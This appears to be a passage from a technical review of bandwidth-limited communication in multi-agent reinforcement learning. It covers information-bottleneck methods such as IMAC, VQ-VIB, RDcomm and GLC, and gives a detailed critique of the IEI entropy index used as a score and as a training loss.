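The derivation starts from the bandwidth limit given earlier, which fixes the number of bits available for each message. A lossless code needs at least as many bits on average as the entropy of the rounded messages, so the bandwidth limits that entropy.

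Wang and colleagues then put the ceiling on mutual information instead. Let x be everything the sender bases its message on, which in IMAC is its own observation and the combined message it last received. The agents should maximise their expected reward R subject to

$$I(x;m) \le I_c.$$

Limiting a message's information doesn't limit its entropy, so a message that is mostly noise can meet the limit and still be too long for the channel. The choice of reference distribution, discussed below, addresses this problem.

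Hard ceilings are awkward to train with, so the method turns the ceiling into a price β:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, I(x;m).$$

A higher β corresponds to a lower ceiling.

The difficulty is that nobody can compute I(x;m) directly. It equals the average distance between the messages the sender would send for one input and the messages it sends overall:

$$I(x;m) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(m\mid x)\,\|\,p(m)\big)\Big].$$

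The sender's network computes p(m|x), a bell curve whose centre and width depend on x. But p(m) is the average of these curves over every input the sender might receive. The average covers four curves in the four-object game and infinitely many in a simulated world, where the mix of inputs also changes as the agents learn to behave differently.

The solution is to replace p(m) with a fixed distribution z(m), called the prior, which is usually a bell curve centred on zero. Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Emergent Communications for Agentic AI Networking*, prove in two lines what this substitution costs:

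$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(m\mid x)\,\|\,z(m)\big)\Big] = I(x;m) + D_{KL}\big(p(m)\,\|\,z(m)\big).$$

The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is at least I(x;m). It is also easy to compute. Training therefore maximises

$$\tilde J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(m\mid x)\,\|\,z(m)\big)\Big],$$

which charges at least the full price for every bit.

The extra term is also useful because it pulls the overall distribution of messages towards z, so a designer can limit the entropy of the messages by choosing a narrow z. Wang and colleagues justify this by treating p(m|x) as roughly equal to z for each input, but if the two were exactly equal, messages wouldn't depend on the input. A sounder reason is that, by the identity above, the total penalty is an upper limit on the gap between p(m) and z, and p(m) can match z even if the distributions for individual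 inputs are narrow and far apart.

### What a message costs

For one component with mean μ and standard deviation σ, measured against a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the charge is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)\ \text{nats}.$$

For a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits. The mean's distance from zero accounts for 2 nats and the narrowness of the curve for the other 0.32. A component with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds 0 nats because it is pure noise.

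Shrinking the message doesn't avoid the penalty. If the sender divides the message by ten, so that its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.05, the penalty rises slightly, to 3.63 bits, whereas differential entropy would fall.

The penalty depends on the prior. The message with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.0 bits against a prior with variance 4 and 11.5 bits against one with variance 0.25, though its content is the same. Duan and colleagues use the same kind of penalty and give all agents the same prior, so they all face the same limit, which is set through the prior's variance. Duan and colleagues also explain that adding noise to messages isn't enough to compress them, because a network could shrink its noise towards zero and pack any amount of detail into the mean. Under the penalty, each tenfold narrowing of the noise adds about 3.3 bits.

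A version of the four-object game shows how β works. Suppose the sender transmits one real number, with mean a for red objects and −a for blue ones and noise of standard deviation σ. The receiver answers by the sign and earns 1 for the right colour and 0 otherwise. Accuracy depends only on the ratio r = a/σ. For a given r, the cheapest choice of scale makes the charge ½ log₂(1 + r²) bits. The best code then depends on the price:

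| Price per bit, in reward | Best r | Colour named correctly | Charge, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 99.9% | 1.66 |
| 0.09 | 2 | 97.7% | 1.16 |
| 0.34 | 1 | 84.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.61 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.16 |

A second component for shape would increase the information penalty without increasing the reward, so the best code omits it, as intended, whenever the penalty weight is above zero. But if the weight is too high, the colour signal is also lost in noise, even though the reward depends on it.

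In the top two rows, the bound exceeds 1 bit, although the message can't carry more than 1 bit about the colour. The messages form two clusters, which a single bell curve describes badly. The bound is therefore loosest for codes that behave like symbols. The Gaussian covariance bound has the same weakness.

### What IMAC achieved

In IMAC, agents send their messages to a scheduler, a network that weights and combines them and returns one combined message to each agent. Wang and colleagues applied the same information penalty to the scheduler's output. They compared IMAC with three methods built for limited bandwidth: TarMAC; GACML, which uses a gate to decide who communicates; and SchedNet, which lets only selected agents send, one number each. They also compared it with a version of MADDPG, a standard multi-agent algorithm, with unlimited communication.

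In cooperative navigation, agents must spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. IMAC learned fastest and kept its lead with 5 and 10 agents. Wang and colleagues attribute the speed to less redundant messages.

In predator–prey, four slow predators chase two faster prey, and both sides communicate. Wang and colleagues set each method's predators against every method's prey and averaged rewards over 1,000 rounds. The table gives each method's mean reward across all five opponents, including itself. Prey lose reward when predators catch them, so values nearer zero are better for the prey.

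| Method | Average reward as predators | Average reward as prey |
|---|---|---|
| IMAC | 29.3 | −9.0 |
| TarMAC | 26.2 | −22.5 |
| MADDPG with communication | 22.8 | −23.9 |
| GACML | 20.2 | −19.8 |
| SchedNet | 14.5 | −33.7 |

IMAC is clearly the best overall, and its advantage is larger for prey than for predators. Against SchedNet's prey, though, IMAC's predators earned 22.7, less than TarMAC's (32.5) and GACML's (25.5), so Wang and colleagues' statement that IMAC's predators beat those of every baseline against the same prey isn't quite right.

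They also added IMAC to QMIX, another standard algorithm, in two simulated StarCraft II battles. Early in training, the combination did no better than QMIX with unlimited communication, and sometimes worse, but it overtook it later.

These baselines differ from IMAC in more than the price on information, so the comparisons can't isolate its effect. Tests that varied β and the prior come closer. In cooperative navigation, a prior with variance 1 worked best, and performance fell when the variance was smaller or larger. An intermediate β also worked best. Wang and colleagues explain that a β set too high destroys useful information, while one set too low leaves redundant detail that slows learning.

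None of these experiments counted transmitted bits, and the simulated narrow channel described earlier gives no definite number either.

### Symbols in a continuous space

*Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication* (Tucker, Levy and colleagues, 2022) combines the bottleneck with discrete symbols in a method called the vector-quantized variational information bottleneck, or VQ-VIB. As in IMAC, the sender's network computes a mean and a width and draws a vector at random. The method then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of K vectors, and passes that entry to the receiver. If both agents store the codebook, the sender needs to transmit only the entry's number, which takes log₂ K bits.

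One-hot symbols are all equally far apart, but codebook vectors can move during training, so symbols with similar meanings can end up close together. Tucker, Shah and colleagues measured this in a colour game in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022). Distances between messages predicted distances between the colours they described, with an r² of 0.97 for codebook vectors and 0.76 for one-hot symbols.

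The objective has three separate weights:

$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[U] \;-\; \lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2 \;-\; \lambda_C\,\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}\big(q(v\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

Utility U is the task reward. Informativeness is how well an additional network, the decoder, can rebuild the sender's input x from the message as a reconstruction x̂, whatever the task. Complexity is I(x;m). The method penalizes complexity before the rounding, on the random vector v. Rounding can't add information, so I(x;m) ≤ I(x;v), and the divergence from a bell curve is an upper bound on I(x;v).

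The four-object game shows how the weights determine the best code. Measure informativeness by H(x|m), the receiver's remaining uncertainty in bits, and let U be 1 for the right colour and 0 otherwise. The constant code earns 0.5λ_U − 2λ_I, the colour code earns λ_U − λ_I − λ_C, and the whole-object code earns λ_U − 2λ_C. The sender should describe the shape exactly when λ_I exceeds λ_C, and should use the constant code when λ_C exceeds λ_I by more than half of λ_U. With only the reward and a penalty on information, as in IMAC, λ_I is zero and describing the shape earns the sender nothing.

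Measuring complexity as I(x;m) doesn't penalize synonyms. If a sender picks at random between two symbols for red, H(m) rises but I(x;m) doesn't. In the *Supplementary Material for Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, Tucker and colleagues note that codes with different vocabulary sizes can be equally good under the bottleneck. They add a small penalty on entropy to favour the smallest vocabulary.

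### Navigation and colour naming

Tucker and colleagues first tested VQ-VIB in a two-dimensional world where the sender sees a target and the receiver has to move to it. The sender can send one message, at the start. The target is one of nine fixed points in one version and can be anywhere in the other.

λ_U and λ_I stayed at 1 while λ_C rose slowly over 10,000 episodes. As λ_C rose, the agents used fewer symbols, each covering a larger region, and the reward fell. The number of available symbols didn't change, so λ_C alone determined how many the agents used. With λ_C at zero, a higher weight on informativeness made learning faster and the final reward higher for every type of sender tested.

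Agents trained with VQ-VIB earned more reward than agents using one-hot symbols at the same complexity. They also did better with 100 codebook entries than with 9, even when their complexity was below the log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits that 9 entries can carry. Agents seem to do better if they start with more messages than they need and use fewer later, as Thomas and colleagues found.

Complexity is measured somewhat differently for the two kinds of sender, though. For one-hot symbols, Tucker and colleagues computed the divergence of the sender's symbol probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals log₂ K − H(m|x). With four symbols, any deterministic sender scores 2 bits, even one that always sends the same symbol. The score falls only if the sender chooses symbols more randomly. Part of VQ-VIB's advantage in the navigation tasks may therefore come from comparing two bounds that are loose in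 different ways.

The penalty on information can also end communication altogether. This happened with one-hot agents when λ_C rose at the rate that suited VQ-VIB, so Tucker and colleagues raised λ_C half as fast for them.

In the colour game, the sender sees a noisy version of one of 330 colour chips, and the receiver must pick it out of two colours. Linguists have recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies name the same chips. Tucker and colleagues gave the agents 330 symbols, enough to name each chip separately, or about 8.4 bits. Human languages typically use only a few colour terms.

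Even with almost no penalty on complexity, the agents didn't use that capacity. The complexity of one-hot agents rose only from about 2.3 to 3.0 bits as λ_I went from 0 to 1. When Tucker and colleagues then raised λ_C, the agents passed through the range of complexity found in the human languages. At each level, the agents were almost as informative as is theoretically possible, as are the human languages.

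For each language, Tucker and colleagues found the agent whose naming system was most like it. They used a dissimilarity score on which lower is better, and they also measured how far each system fell short of the theoretical limit:

| System | Distance from the nearest human languages | Shortfall from the theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, all three terms | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| One-hot, all three terms | 0.16 | 0.05 |
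| VQ-VIB, task reward only | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Theoretically optimal systems | 0.18 | 0 |

Agents trained only on reward resembled human languages much less. Some of this difference comes from the method. A run with a rising price on information produces many systems of different complexity, and each language can be matched with the closest one, while reward-only agents settled in a narrow range and left fewer systems to match. Within the margin of variation, the agents trained with a price were no closer to human languages than the theoretical optimum was, so playing a game may contribute little to the match. Much of it probably comes from the colour space, which reflects human perception.

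In a variation, the sender also saw the wrong colour that the receiver would have to rule out. It then distinguished shades of orange more finely when the wrong colour was orange, and shades of purple more finely when it was purple. A sender that knows the receiver's side information can thus use its bits for the distinctions the receiver needs to make.

### Paying per message

VQ-VIB penalizes information, but the load on a radio link depends on the number and length of the messages an agent sends. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) penalizes both. The sender has a codebook of 16 vectors, so each message takes 4 bits, and a learned gate decides at each step whether to send anything.

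The training objective penalizes the divergence from a fixed prior, again measured before rounding, and the gate's probability of opening. The task reward also falls by 0.1 for every message. After training, the symbols were estimated to keep about 88% of the information in the unrounded vectors.

The method was tested in one simulated task, a search-and-rescue game on a 20 by 20 grid. Four agents, each seeing a 5 by 5 area, look for three to five targets among moving obstacles. The results are averages over eight training runs.

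| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Sharing full observations | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Bottleneck with real-valued messages | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Gated symbols | 38.8% | 800 |

The gated method used 71.4% fewer bits than full sharing and succeeded slightly more often. Most of the saving seems to come from the penalties on sending. Without either penalty, the agents used 2,891 bits and succeeded 35.2% of the time. They used 1,245 bits with only the penalty in the reward and 1,090 with only the penalty on the gate. The bottleneck with real-valued messages saved 7% and did worse than full sharing. This makes sense, since penalizing information doesn't shorten a message whose format is fixed.

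The bit count also omits information conveyed by timing. When an agent sends only at certain moments, the others learn from its silence as well as its messages. A gate that opens a quarter of the time can convey up to 0.81 bits per step through timing alone, on top of the 4 bits in each message. The gated agents may therefore exchange more information than the 800 bits counted.

Farooq and Iqbal also offer a way to avoid choosing the penalty on information by hand. The designer sets a budget, and training raises the penalty when the agents exceed the budget and lowers it when they stay below. This kept average violations of the budget under 2%, compared with 8% for a fixed penalty, but it needed more careful tuning.

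### A price set by the task's own errors

Rate-distortion theory concerns the fewest bits needed to describe something with at most a given amount of error, called distortion. Distortion is usually the difference between the original and the reconstruction. *Rate-Distortion Optimized Pragmatic Communication for Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it by the task, for vehicles and roadside units that share what their sensors detect. Distortion is then the extra error in the receiver's best possible prediction when it gets the message instead of everything the sender saw.

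Their formula for the lowest rate, with the symbols used for Guess Number, is

$$\text{Rate}(\delta) = I(\ell;x\mid s) - \delta,$$

where ℓ is the correct answer, s the receiver's own observation and δ the error allowed. If x and s together settle the answer and no error is allowed, the rate is H(ℓ|s), the task minimum. Liu and colleagues derive two conditions for reaching it. The message must contain nothing irrelevant to the task, H(m|ℓ) = 0, and nothing the receiver already has, I(m;s) = 0. These correspond to the two parts of excess information.

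The formula gives a lower limit, but a sender that can't see what the receiver already knows can't always reach it, as in the game with 64 kinds of object.

Liu and colleagues' system, RDcomm, gets around this problem by having the sender first transmit a coarse summary of its map. A small network then compares the summary with the receiver's map and scores how much they overlap at each location. Like the neural estimators of mutual information described earlier, the network has learned to tell true pairs (features from the same place) from random ones, but RDcomm uses its output only to rank locations. The sender then transmits the detailed codes where the overlap is low. The summary takes up 9–11% of the total traffic.

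RDcomm does not penalize information during training. The sender uses two thresholds, one for overlap and one for relevance to the task, to decide what to transmit. It then compresses the result with Huffman coding, weighting each symbol by how much it contributes to confident detections. This saved 25–30% of the traffic compared with ordinary counts. Ordinary counts give the shortest average length over all the symbols in the map, but the sender never transmits most of those symbols. If empty road fills most of the map and cars fill most of the messages, the short codewords should go to cars.

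Liu and colleagues counted the bits RDcomm would send. On a dataset with real sensor recordings from a car and a roadside unit, cutting the total from 9,054 bits to 449 lowered detection accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79, and cutting it to 166 lowered accuracy to 0.76. In a separate test that ignored the receiver's own observation, they estimated that the minimum for labelling a road map was no more than 2 bits per pixel. RDcomm used 4 bits per pixel and kept 95% of the accuracy achieved with 4,096. Compared with earlier methods, it cut traffic by a factor of 4 to 108, depending on the dataset and sensor.

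This is the most direct evidence that a method can approach a task minimum in practice, but it comes only from perception tasks, where every training example has a correct answer. In most reinforcement learning tasks, ℓ is unknown.

### Grounding the messages in human language

*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents GLC, a method that aims to make messages both short and readable. Language-model agents based on GPT-4 first play a game while talking to each other in English, and GLC records what they say in each situation. New agents then learn to play the same game by sending discrete symbols. Training rewards them when a vector computed from their symbols points in the same direction as a vector for the English message from that situation. A further training term makes messages that different agents send at around the same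 time more similar.

GLC has no term that penalizes the amount of information in a message, although Du and colleagues present it as an information bottleneck. They treat its reconstruction loss as the compression term. This loss measures how well a decoder can rebuild the sender's internal state from the message, so lowering it favors messages that keep more information about that state. In VQ-VIB, a similar term rewards informativeness. The compression in GLC comes from the channel, which allows 32 bits per step.

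One experiment compared GLC with several methods, including LangGround and aeComm, in a predator–prey game on a 5 by 5 grid, where each of three predators can see the prey only when in the same cell. LangGround also learns from English messages but sends real-valued vectors. aeComm sends symbols from which a decoder can rebuild the sender's observation.

| Method | Bits per step | Steps to finish | Total bits |
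|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 32 | 8.7 | 278 |
| aeComm | 24 | 10.6 | 254 |
| VQ-VIB | 58 | 15.9 | 922 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 10.8 | 88,474 |
| IC3Net | 8,192 | 15.0 | 122,880 |
| No communication | 0 | 19.8 | 0 |

The totals are the format's maximum bits per step multiplied by the number of steps, so they don't measure what the messages contained. GLC agents finished soonest, but aeComm used fewer bits. Du and colleagues also gradually raised the weight on reconstruction during training and report that the agents learned a more compressed protocol. However, each step still used 32 bits, and the total fell from 308 bits to 279 only because the agents finished in 8.7 steps instead of 9.6.

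The evidence on readability is better. Without the English examples, the similarity between the agents' messages and the matching English ones fell from 0.87 to 0.06, and the agents needed 10.9 steps instead of 9.1. Two GLC agents teamed with a GPT-4 agent took 14.2 steps, compared with 17.7 for two aeComm agents with the same partner. However, grounding didn't extend far beyond the examples. On a larger grid, similarity was 0.83 when the English examples covered every situation and 0.43 when they covered half of them.

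### Bits that a later task or a noisy channel would need

Penalizing information during training removes whatever doesn't help with the training task, even if it would help with another task. If the agents in the four-object game learn the colour code and the task then changes to naming the shape, no new receiver can succeed with the old messages, so the sender has to learn again too. The whole-object code uses one more bit per message, but it would need only a new receiver. Xiao and colleagues prove limits on how much worse agents trained with a bottleneck can do in situations they haven't met, but only for the tasks they trained on.

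Rewarding informativeness is a partial remedy. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* reports that VQ-VIB agents under more pressure to be informative did better on harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs. But if informativeness is measured by reconstruction error, the reward depends on how the input is encoded. If the sender's input gives colour as 0 or 10 and shape as 0 or 1, losing the colour produces a hundred times the squared error of losing the shape. Agents whose messages can't hold both will then learn to send the colour, even if a later task needs the shape.

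Noise raises a similar problem. The price of a message with several symbols is usually a sum over the symbols, as in *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning*, so repeating a message doubles its price. In the earlier example with eight meanings, a second copy would add 3 bits and cut failures from 20% to 4%. If the reward for success is 1, the copy is worth sending only when the price is below about 0.05 per bit. On a noiseless training channel, the copy adds no reward, so any price removes it.

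Designers can train agents with damaged messages, so that the reward encourages protection, but they then have to guess what kind of damage will occur. Farooq and Iqbal's agents kept 85% of their performance when the channel lost 20% of messages, and 78% when losses came in bursts. In *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a channel that cuts off the end of each message. Their sender produces its message piece by piece, and a training term rewards messages that still work when cut short. In a task where agents inspect objects and map their surroundings, the method's average return was about as good as that of other methods, and it was more reliable when bandwidth was tightest. The order of the bits in a message can therefore matter as well as their number,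 but a penalty per bit doesn't depend on order.

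## An index of entropy per success, as a score and as a training loss

An information bottleneck penalizes the information in messages, which training can only approximate. Xinren Zhang and co-authors proposed a penalty that can be computed from just the numbers in the messages and the success rate. Their Information Entropy Efficiency Index (IEI) is the average entropy of the messages divided by the share of episodes in which the agents succeed. They treat a lower value as more compact communication when ranking algorithms, and they also add the index to the training loss.

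The index developed over three papers. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, October 2025) described it in words, and Zhang and colleagues gave a formula in November 2025. The June 2026 version, published by Zhang and colleagues in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, adds a footnote explaining where the probabilities in the formula come from, which readers must know to tell what the index measures.

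### Entropy within a single vector

Let S be the success rate, and let m_k be component k of one agent's message vector. Then

$$\text{IEI} = \frac{H}{S}, \qquad H(M) = -\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|m_k|}{\sum_j |m_j|},$$

where H is the average of H(M) over all agents and communication rounds. The footnote supplies the last formula: take the absolute value of each component and divide by the sum.

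These shares add up to 1, but they aren't the probabilities of any event, because the sender sends every component each time instead of choosing one at random. Component entropy describes how evenly the components share the vector's total size. Computing it takes only one message, while estimating message entropy takes many.

Zhang and colleagues use vectors with 128 components, so component entropy can't exceed log₂ 128 = 7 bits. It reaches that maximum when all components are equally large. Here is how it scores four simple codes:

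| Code | Component entropy, bits | Information a message can carry, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every component is 1, whatever the sender sees | 7 | 0 |
| A 1 in one of 128 places, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 7 |
| Each component is +1 or −1 | 7 | up to 128 |
| One component holds any real number, the rest are 0 | 0 | no limit |

The flat vector conveys nothing and gets the worst possible score, while the one-hot code can indicate any of 128 positions and gets the best. A code that uses only plus and minus signs always scores 7, whether it has two messages or 2¹²⁸, because taking absolute values removes the signs.

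The score also depends on the coordinates the sender uses. A Hadamard matrix is a grid of plus and minus ones whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. If a sender multiplies its one-hot messages by a 128 by 128 Hadamard matrix, each message becomes a row of 128 signs, and component entropy rises from 0 to 7 bits. The receiver can reverse the multiplication exactly, so the messages carry the same information as before.

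Component entropy does have one advantage over differential entropy, because it stays the same when a message shrinks tenfold. It's also a reasonable measure of concentration, since a vector with component entropy H is about as concentrated as one with 2^H equal components and zeros elsewhere. An entropy of 5 bits, for example, corresponds to 32 components out of 128. Concentration could save bandwidth if the sender transmitted only the large components. Sending 32 components as 32-bit numbers, each with a 7-bit position label, would take 1,248 bits instead of 4,096 for the full vector. But Zhang and colleagues count messages, not bits, and they don't test whether receivers need the small components.

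The earlier versions can be read in other ways. In October, Zhang and colleagues called IEI a ratio in their introduction, but later in the paper they defined it as the average entropy alone, computed from the distribution of values within the vector. That distribution could be a count of how often each value occurs, in which case the flat vector would score 0 bits instead of 7. The November formula uses a normalised distribution but doesn't specify how to normalise. Neural networks usually normalise with softmax, which raises e to the power of each component and then divides by the sum. With softmax, the one-hot vector would score 6.99 bits instead of 0. The index values in the November and June papers are similar, which suggests that both used absolute values.

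As with the companion index of similarity between agents, it's unclear which vector IEI describes. In October the vector was the agent's outgoing message, but the later formulas use the symbol for the combined message. If four agents send one-hot vectors with their 1s in different places, each vector has a component entropy of 0 bits, while their average has 2 bits.

### Traffic Junction

All the IEI results come from one task, Traffic Junction, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced. Cars enter a grid at random times and drive along fixed routes that cross. At each step a car can only advance or brake. Cars collide if they are in the same cell, and an episode succeeds if there are no collisions. The original version had a four-way junction on a 14 by 14 grid and at most ten cars. Zhang and colleagues use the easy level, which has two one-way roads on a 7 by 7 grid, at most five cars,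 and episodes of 20 steps. At each step, a car arrives at an entry point with probability 0.3.

In the usual version, each car loses 10 points for a collision, and at each step it loses 0.01 points for every step it has already spent on the grid. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), who built IC3Net, explain in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* that the time penalty prevents traffic jams. The October paper gives the same rewards, but the June paper lists a penalty of 1 per collision and no time penalty. The success rate counts only collisions, so it wouldn't show whether cars mostly wait.

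How much the cars need to communicate depends on how far they can see. Singh and colleagues set vision to zero, so each car knew only its own location. On the easy level, teams succeeded in about 30% of episodes without communication and in 93% with either CommNet or IC3Net. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) reproduced the gap, with 30% for agents that could not communicate and 97% for agents with an unlimited channel. In the IEI experiments, Zhang and colleagues let each car see one cell around itself. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that communication helps less as vision widens, so messages probably matter less in the IEI experiments than in those of Singh and colleagues.

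None of the three IEI papers reports how well cars with this vision do without communicating. This is a serious gap because a high success rate doesn't prove that agents use their messages. On the medium level, *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) reports success rates of 79.2% for a baseline without communication and 78.1% for IC3Net.

### IEI as a score

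Zhang and colleagues computed IEI throughout training for CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC, GA-Comm and MAGIC, with one round of communication per step. For all five, it fell from between 20 and 23 to between about 5 and 8. They take the decline as evidence that agents learn to encode information more compactly, and it gave them the idea of adding the index to the loss.

Most of the decline must come from the rise in the success rate. Component entropy can't exceed 7 bits, so an IEI of 20 implies a success rate of at most 7/20 = 0.35, and an IEI of 23 implies at most 0.30. Cars that can neither see nor communicate succeed about that often. Messages start as random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives them a component entropy of about 6.7 bits, so the actual rates were probably between 0.29 and 0.34. If success then rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while component entropy stays at 6.7 bits, IEI falls from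 22 to 7.4.

As with the similarity index, dividing by success affects how algorithms rank. In June, MAGIC ended with an IEI of 6.71 and CommNet with 7.5, so MAGIC looks more compact. Multiplying by their success rates gives component entropies of about 6.0 bits for MAGIC and 5.6 for CommNet. MAGIC's vectors were therefore more spread out, and it ranks better because its cars crash less.

A ratio also lets a team make up for crashes with lower entropy. A team that succeeds half the time with 2.5 bits gets the same score as a team that always succeeds with 5 bits. A team can even get the best possible score, zero, without communicating any information, if every car always sends the same one-hot vector and the team sometimes succeeds by luck.

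### IEI in the loss

The loss that Zhang and colleagues add doesn't use the ratio itself. Dividing by a success rate near zero would make the penalty enormous early in training, so they replace H/S with

$$\Phi = H\,(1-\beta S),$$

where β is 0.5 and any success rate below 0.05 counts as 0.05. If L is the ordinary loss, the training loss becomes L + wΦ. The weight w changes during training:

$$w = \frac{\alpha L}{\Phi + \epsilon}, \quad \text{kept between } 0.00001 \text{ and } 0.005,$$

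with α = 0.01 and a tiny ε that prevents division by zero.

The success rate acts as a constant here because it doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights, so the loss's gradient comes only from H. Training therefore enlarges any component whose share of the total is above 2^(−H) and shrinks the others. When H is 5 bits, the threshold is a share of 1/32. For a code made only of plus and minus signs, the gradient is zero because all components have equal shares.

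Zhang and colleagues write that the pressure toward compact messages grows as agents succeed more often. Their note on the algorithm describes the opposite, a milder penalty as success approaches 1. The formula matches the note, since the factor 1 − βS falls from about 0.98 at the lowest success rate to 0.5 at perfect success.

When the dynamic weight w is within its limits, Φ cancels, and the added term wΦ is αL, or 1% of the ordinary loss. The penalty for one extra bit of component entropy, w(1 − βS), then equals αL/H, which contains neither β nor the success rate. The success factor matters only when w reaches one of its limits, where it always lowers the penalty.

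The table works through some made-up but plausible values.

| Situation | L | H, bits | S | Weight w | Charge per bit | Added term as share of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.005 (upper limit) | 0.0043 | 0.26% |
| Later, loss unchanged | 10 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.005 (upper limit) | 0.0026 | 0.13% |
| Later, loss much smaller | 1 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.0038 | 0.0020 | 1% |
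| Later, loss negative | −1 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.00001 (lower limit) | 0.000005 | almost none |

In each of the later cases, the penalty per bit is lower than it was early in training. The emphasis on entropy can still grow in a weaker sense, because the added term makes up a larger share of the total when the ordinary loss shrinks, as the third row shows. But that depends on the loss and not directly on success. The loss can also turn negative when agents do worse than predicted by the critic, the network that estimates their reward. The penalty then practically disappears, but this relief applies to unexpected setbacks, not to agents that are reliably bad.

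The size of L also depends on the rewards. The critic's part of the loss is a squared error, so it could be about a hundred times larger with a collision penalty of 10 than with a penalty of 1. Because the October and June papers give different penalties, it's hard to know whether w was usually at its upper limit.

The effect of the added term also depends on how the software treats w. If it holds w fixed when computing the slope of the loss, training pushes H down as intended. If it differentiates through w as well, the added term is just 1% of L whenever w is within its limits, so it only multiplies every slope by 1.01. The Adam optimiser that Zhang and colleagues use would cancel even that, because it rescales its updates. Their published algorithm is consistent with both treatments.

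### Results on five algorithms

Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm with and without the new term for up to 2,000 epochs, using three random seeds. The table gives the average success rate over the three runs and its standard deviation. The last column is the standard error of the gain, calculated from those deviations.

| Algorithm | Success without IEI term | Success with IEI term | Gain | Standard error of gain |
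|---|---|---|---|---|
| TarMAC | 0.789 ± 0.003 | 0.983 ± 0.019 | 0.194 | 0.011 |
| CommNet | 0.748 ± 0.292 | 0.916 ± 0.112 | 0.168 | 0.181 |
| IC3Net | 0.874 ± 0.170 | 0.998 ± 0.001 | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| MAGIC | 0.904 ± 0.099 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.096 | 0.057 |
| GA-Comm | 0.975 ± 0.029 | 0.962 ± 0.000 | −0.013 | 0.016 |

Only TarMAC's gain is large compared with its uncertainty. CommNet's gain is smaller than its standard error, and a single poor run could account for much of it. Two runs at 92% and one at 41% would give exactly the average and spread reported for CommNet without the term. The gains for CommNet, IC3Net and MAGIC might therefore mean that fewer runs got stuck. That would be useful, but it would take far more than three runs to establish. GA-Comm did slightly worse with the term, although Zhang and colleagues write that the term raised success for every algorithm.

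These figures are also the highest success rates reached during training, not the final ones. Taking the best of many noisy measurements overstates the performance of every method, especially unstable ones.

The number of messages per epoch barely changed. It fell by about 7% for MAGIC and CommNet, rose by 2% for IC3Net, and changed by less than 1% for TarMAC and GA-Comm. This is expected, since the term penalizes the shape of a message and not the act of sending it. Some of the counts have a reported spread of exactly zero. Three independent runs of a random task are unlikely to produce the same total out of roughly 770,000 messages, so these counts probably come from a single run.

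The new term compares more favourably with adding a second round of communication. Without the term, MAGIC, CommNet, TarMAC and IC3Net all had success rates above 99% with two rounds, but they sent between 1.4 and 1.9 million messages per epoch. With the term and one round, MAGIC and IC3Net matched those success rates with about half the messages, and TarMAC came within about a percentage point. CommNet remained 8 points behind. If the gains hold up in more runs, the term would be a useful way to reduce communication, because it adds no computation after training.

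Zhang and colleagues also trained IC3Net with several combinations of α and β, and every combination did better than IC3Net without the term. The worst combination, α = 0.02 with β = 0.7, was also the most erratic. They attribute this to a penalty that penalized necessary communication too strongly, but a higher β can only weaken the penalty. The differences between settings may just be variation between runs.

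### Training with both indices in 2025

The two 2025 papers include both IEI and the similarity index in the loss, and the June paper drops the similarity index. The table compares success rates before and after for all three papers.

| Algorithm | October 2025, both terms | November 2025, both terms | June 2026, IEI term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.715 → 0.998 | 0.72 → 0.99 | 0.748 → 0.916 |
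| TarMAC | 0.794 → 0.976 | 0.79 → 0.95 | 0.789 → 0.983 |
| IC3Net | 0.877 → 1.000 | 0.88 → 1.00 | 0.874 → 0.998 |
| MAGIC | 0.967 → 1.000 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 0.904 → 1.000 |
| GA-Comm | 0.961 → 0.986 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.975 → 0.962 |

The pattern for TarMAC and IC3Net is consistent, so the IEI term alone seems to be enough for them, if either term has any effect. CommNet did better with both terms, possibly because of the similarity term or one unlucky run in June. The figures for unmodified MAGIC range from 0.89 to 0.967, a difference of almost 8 points between runs of the same algorithm on what should be the same task. That difference is nearly as large as the gain credited to the new loss in June.

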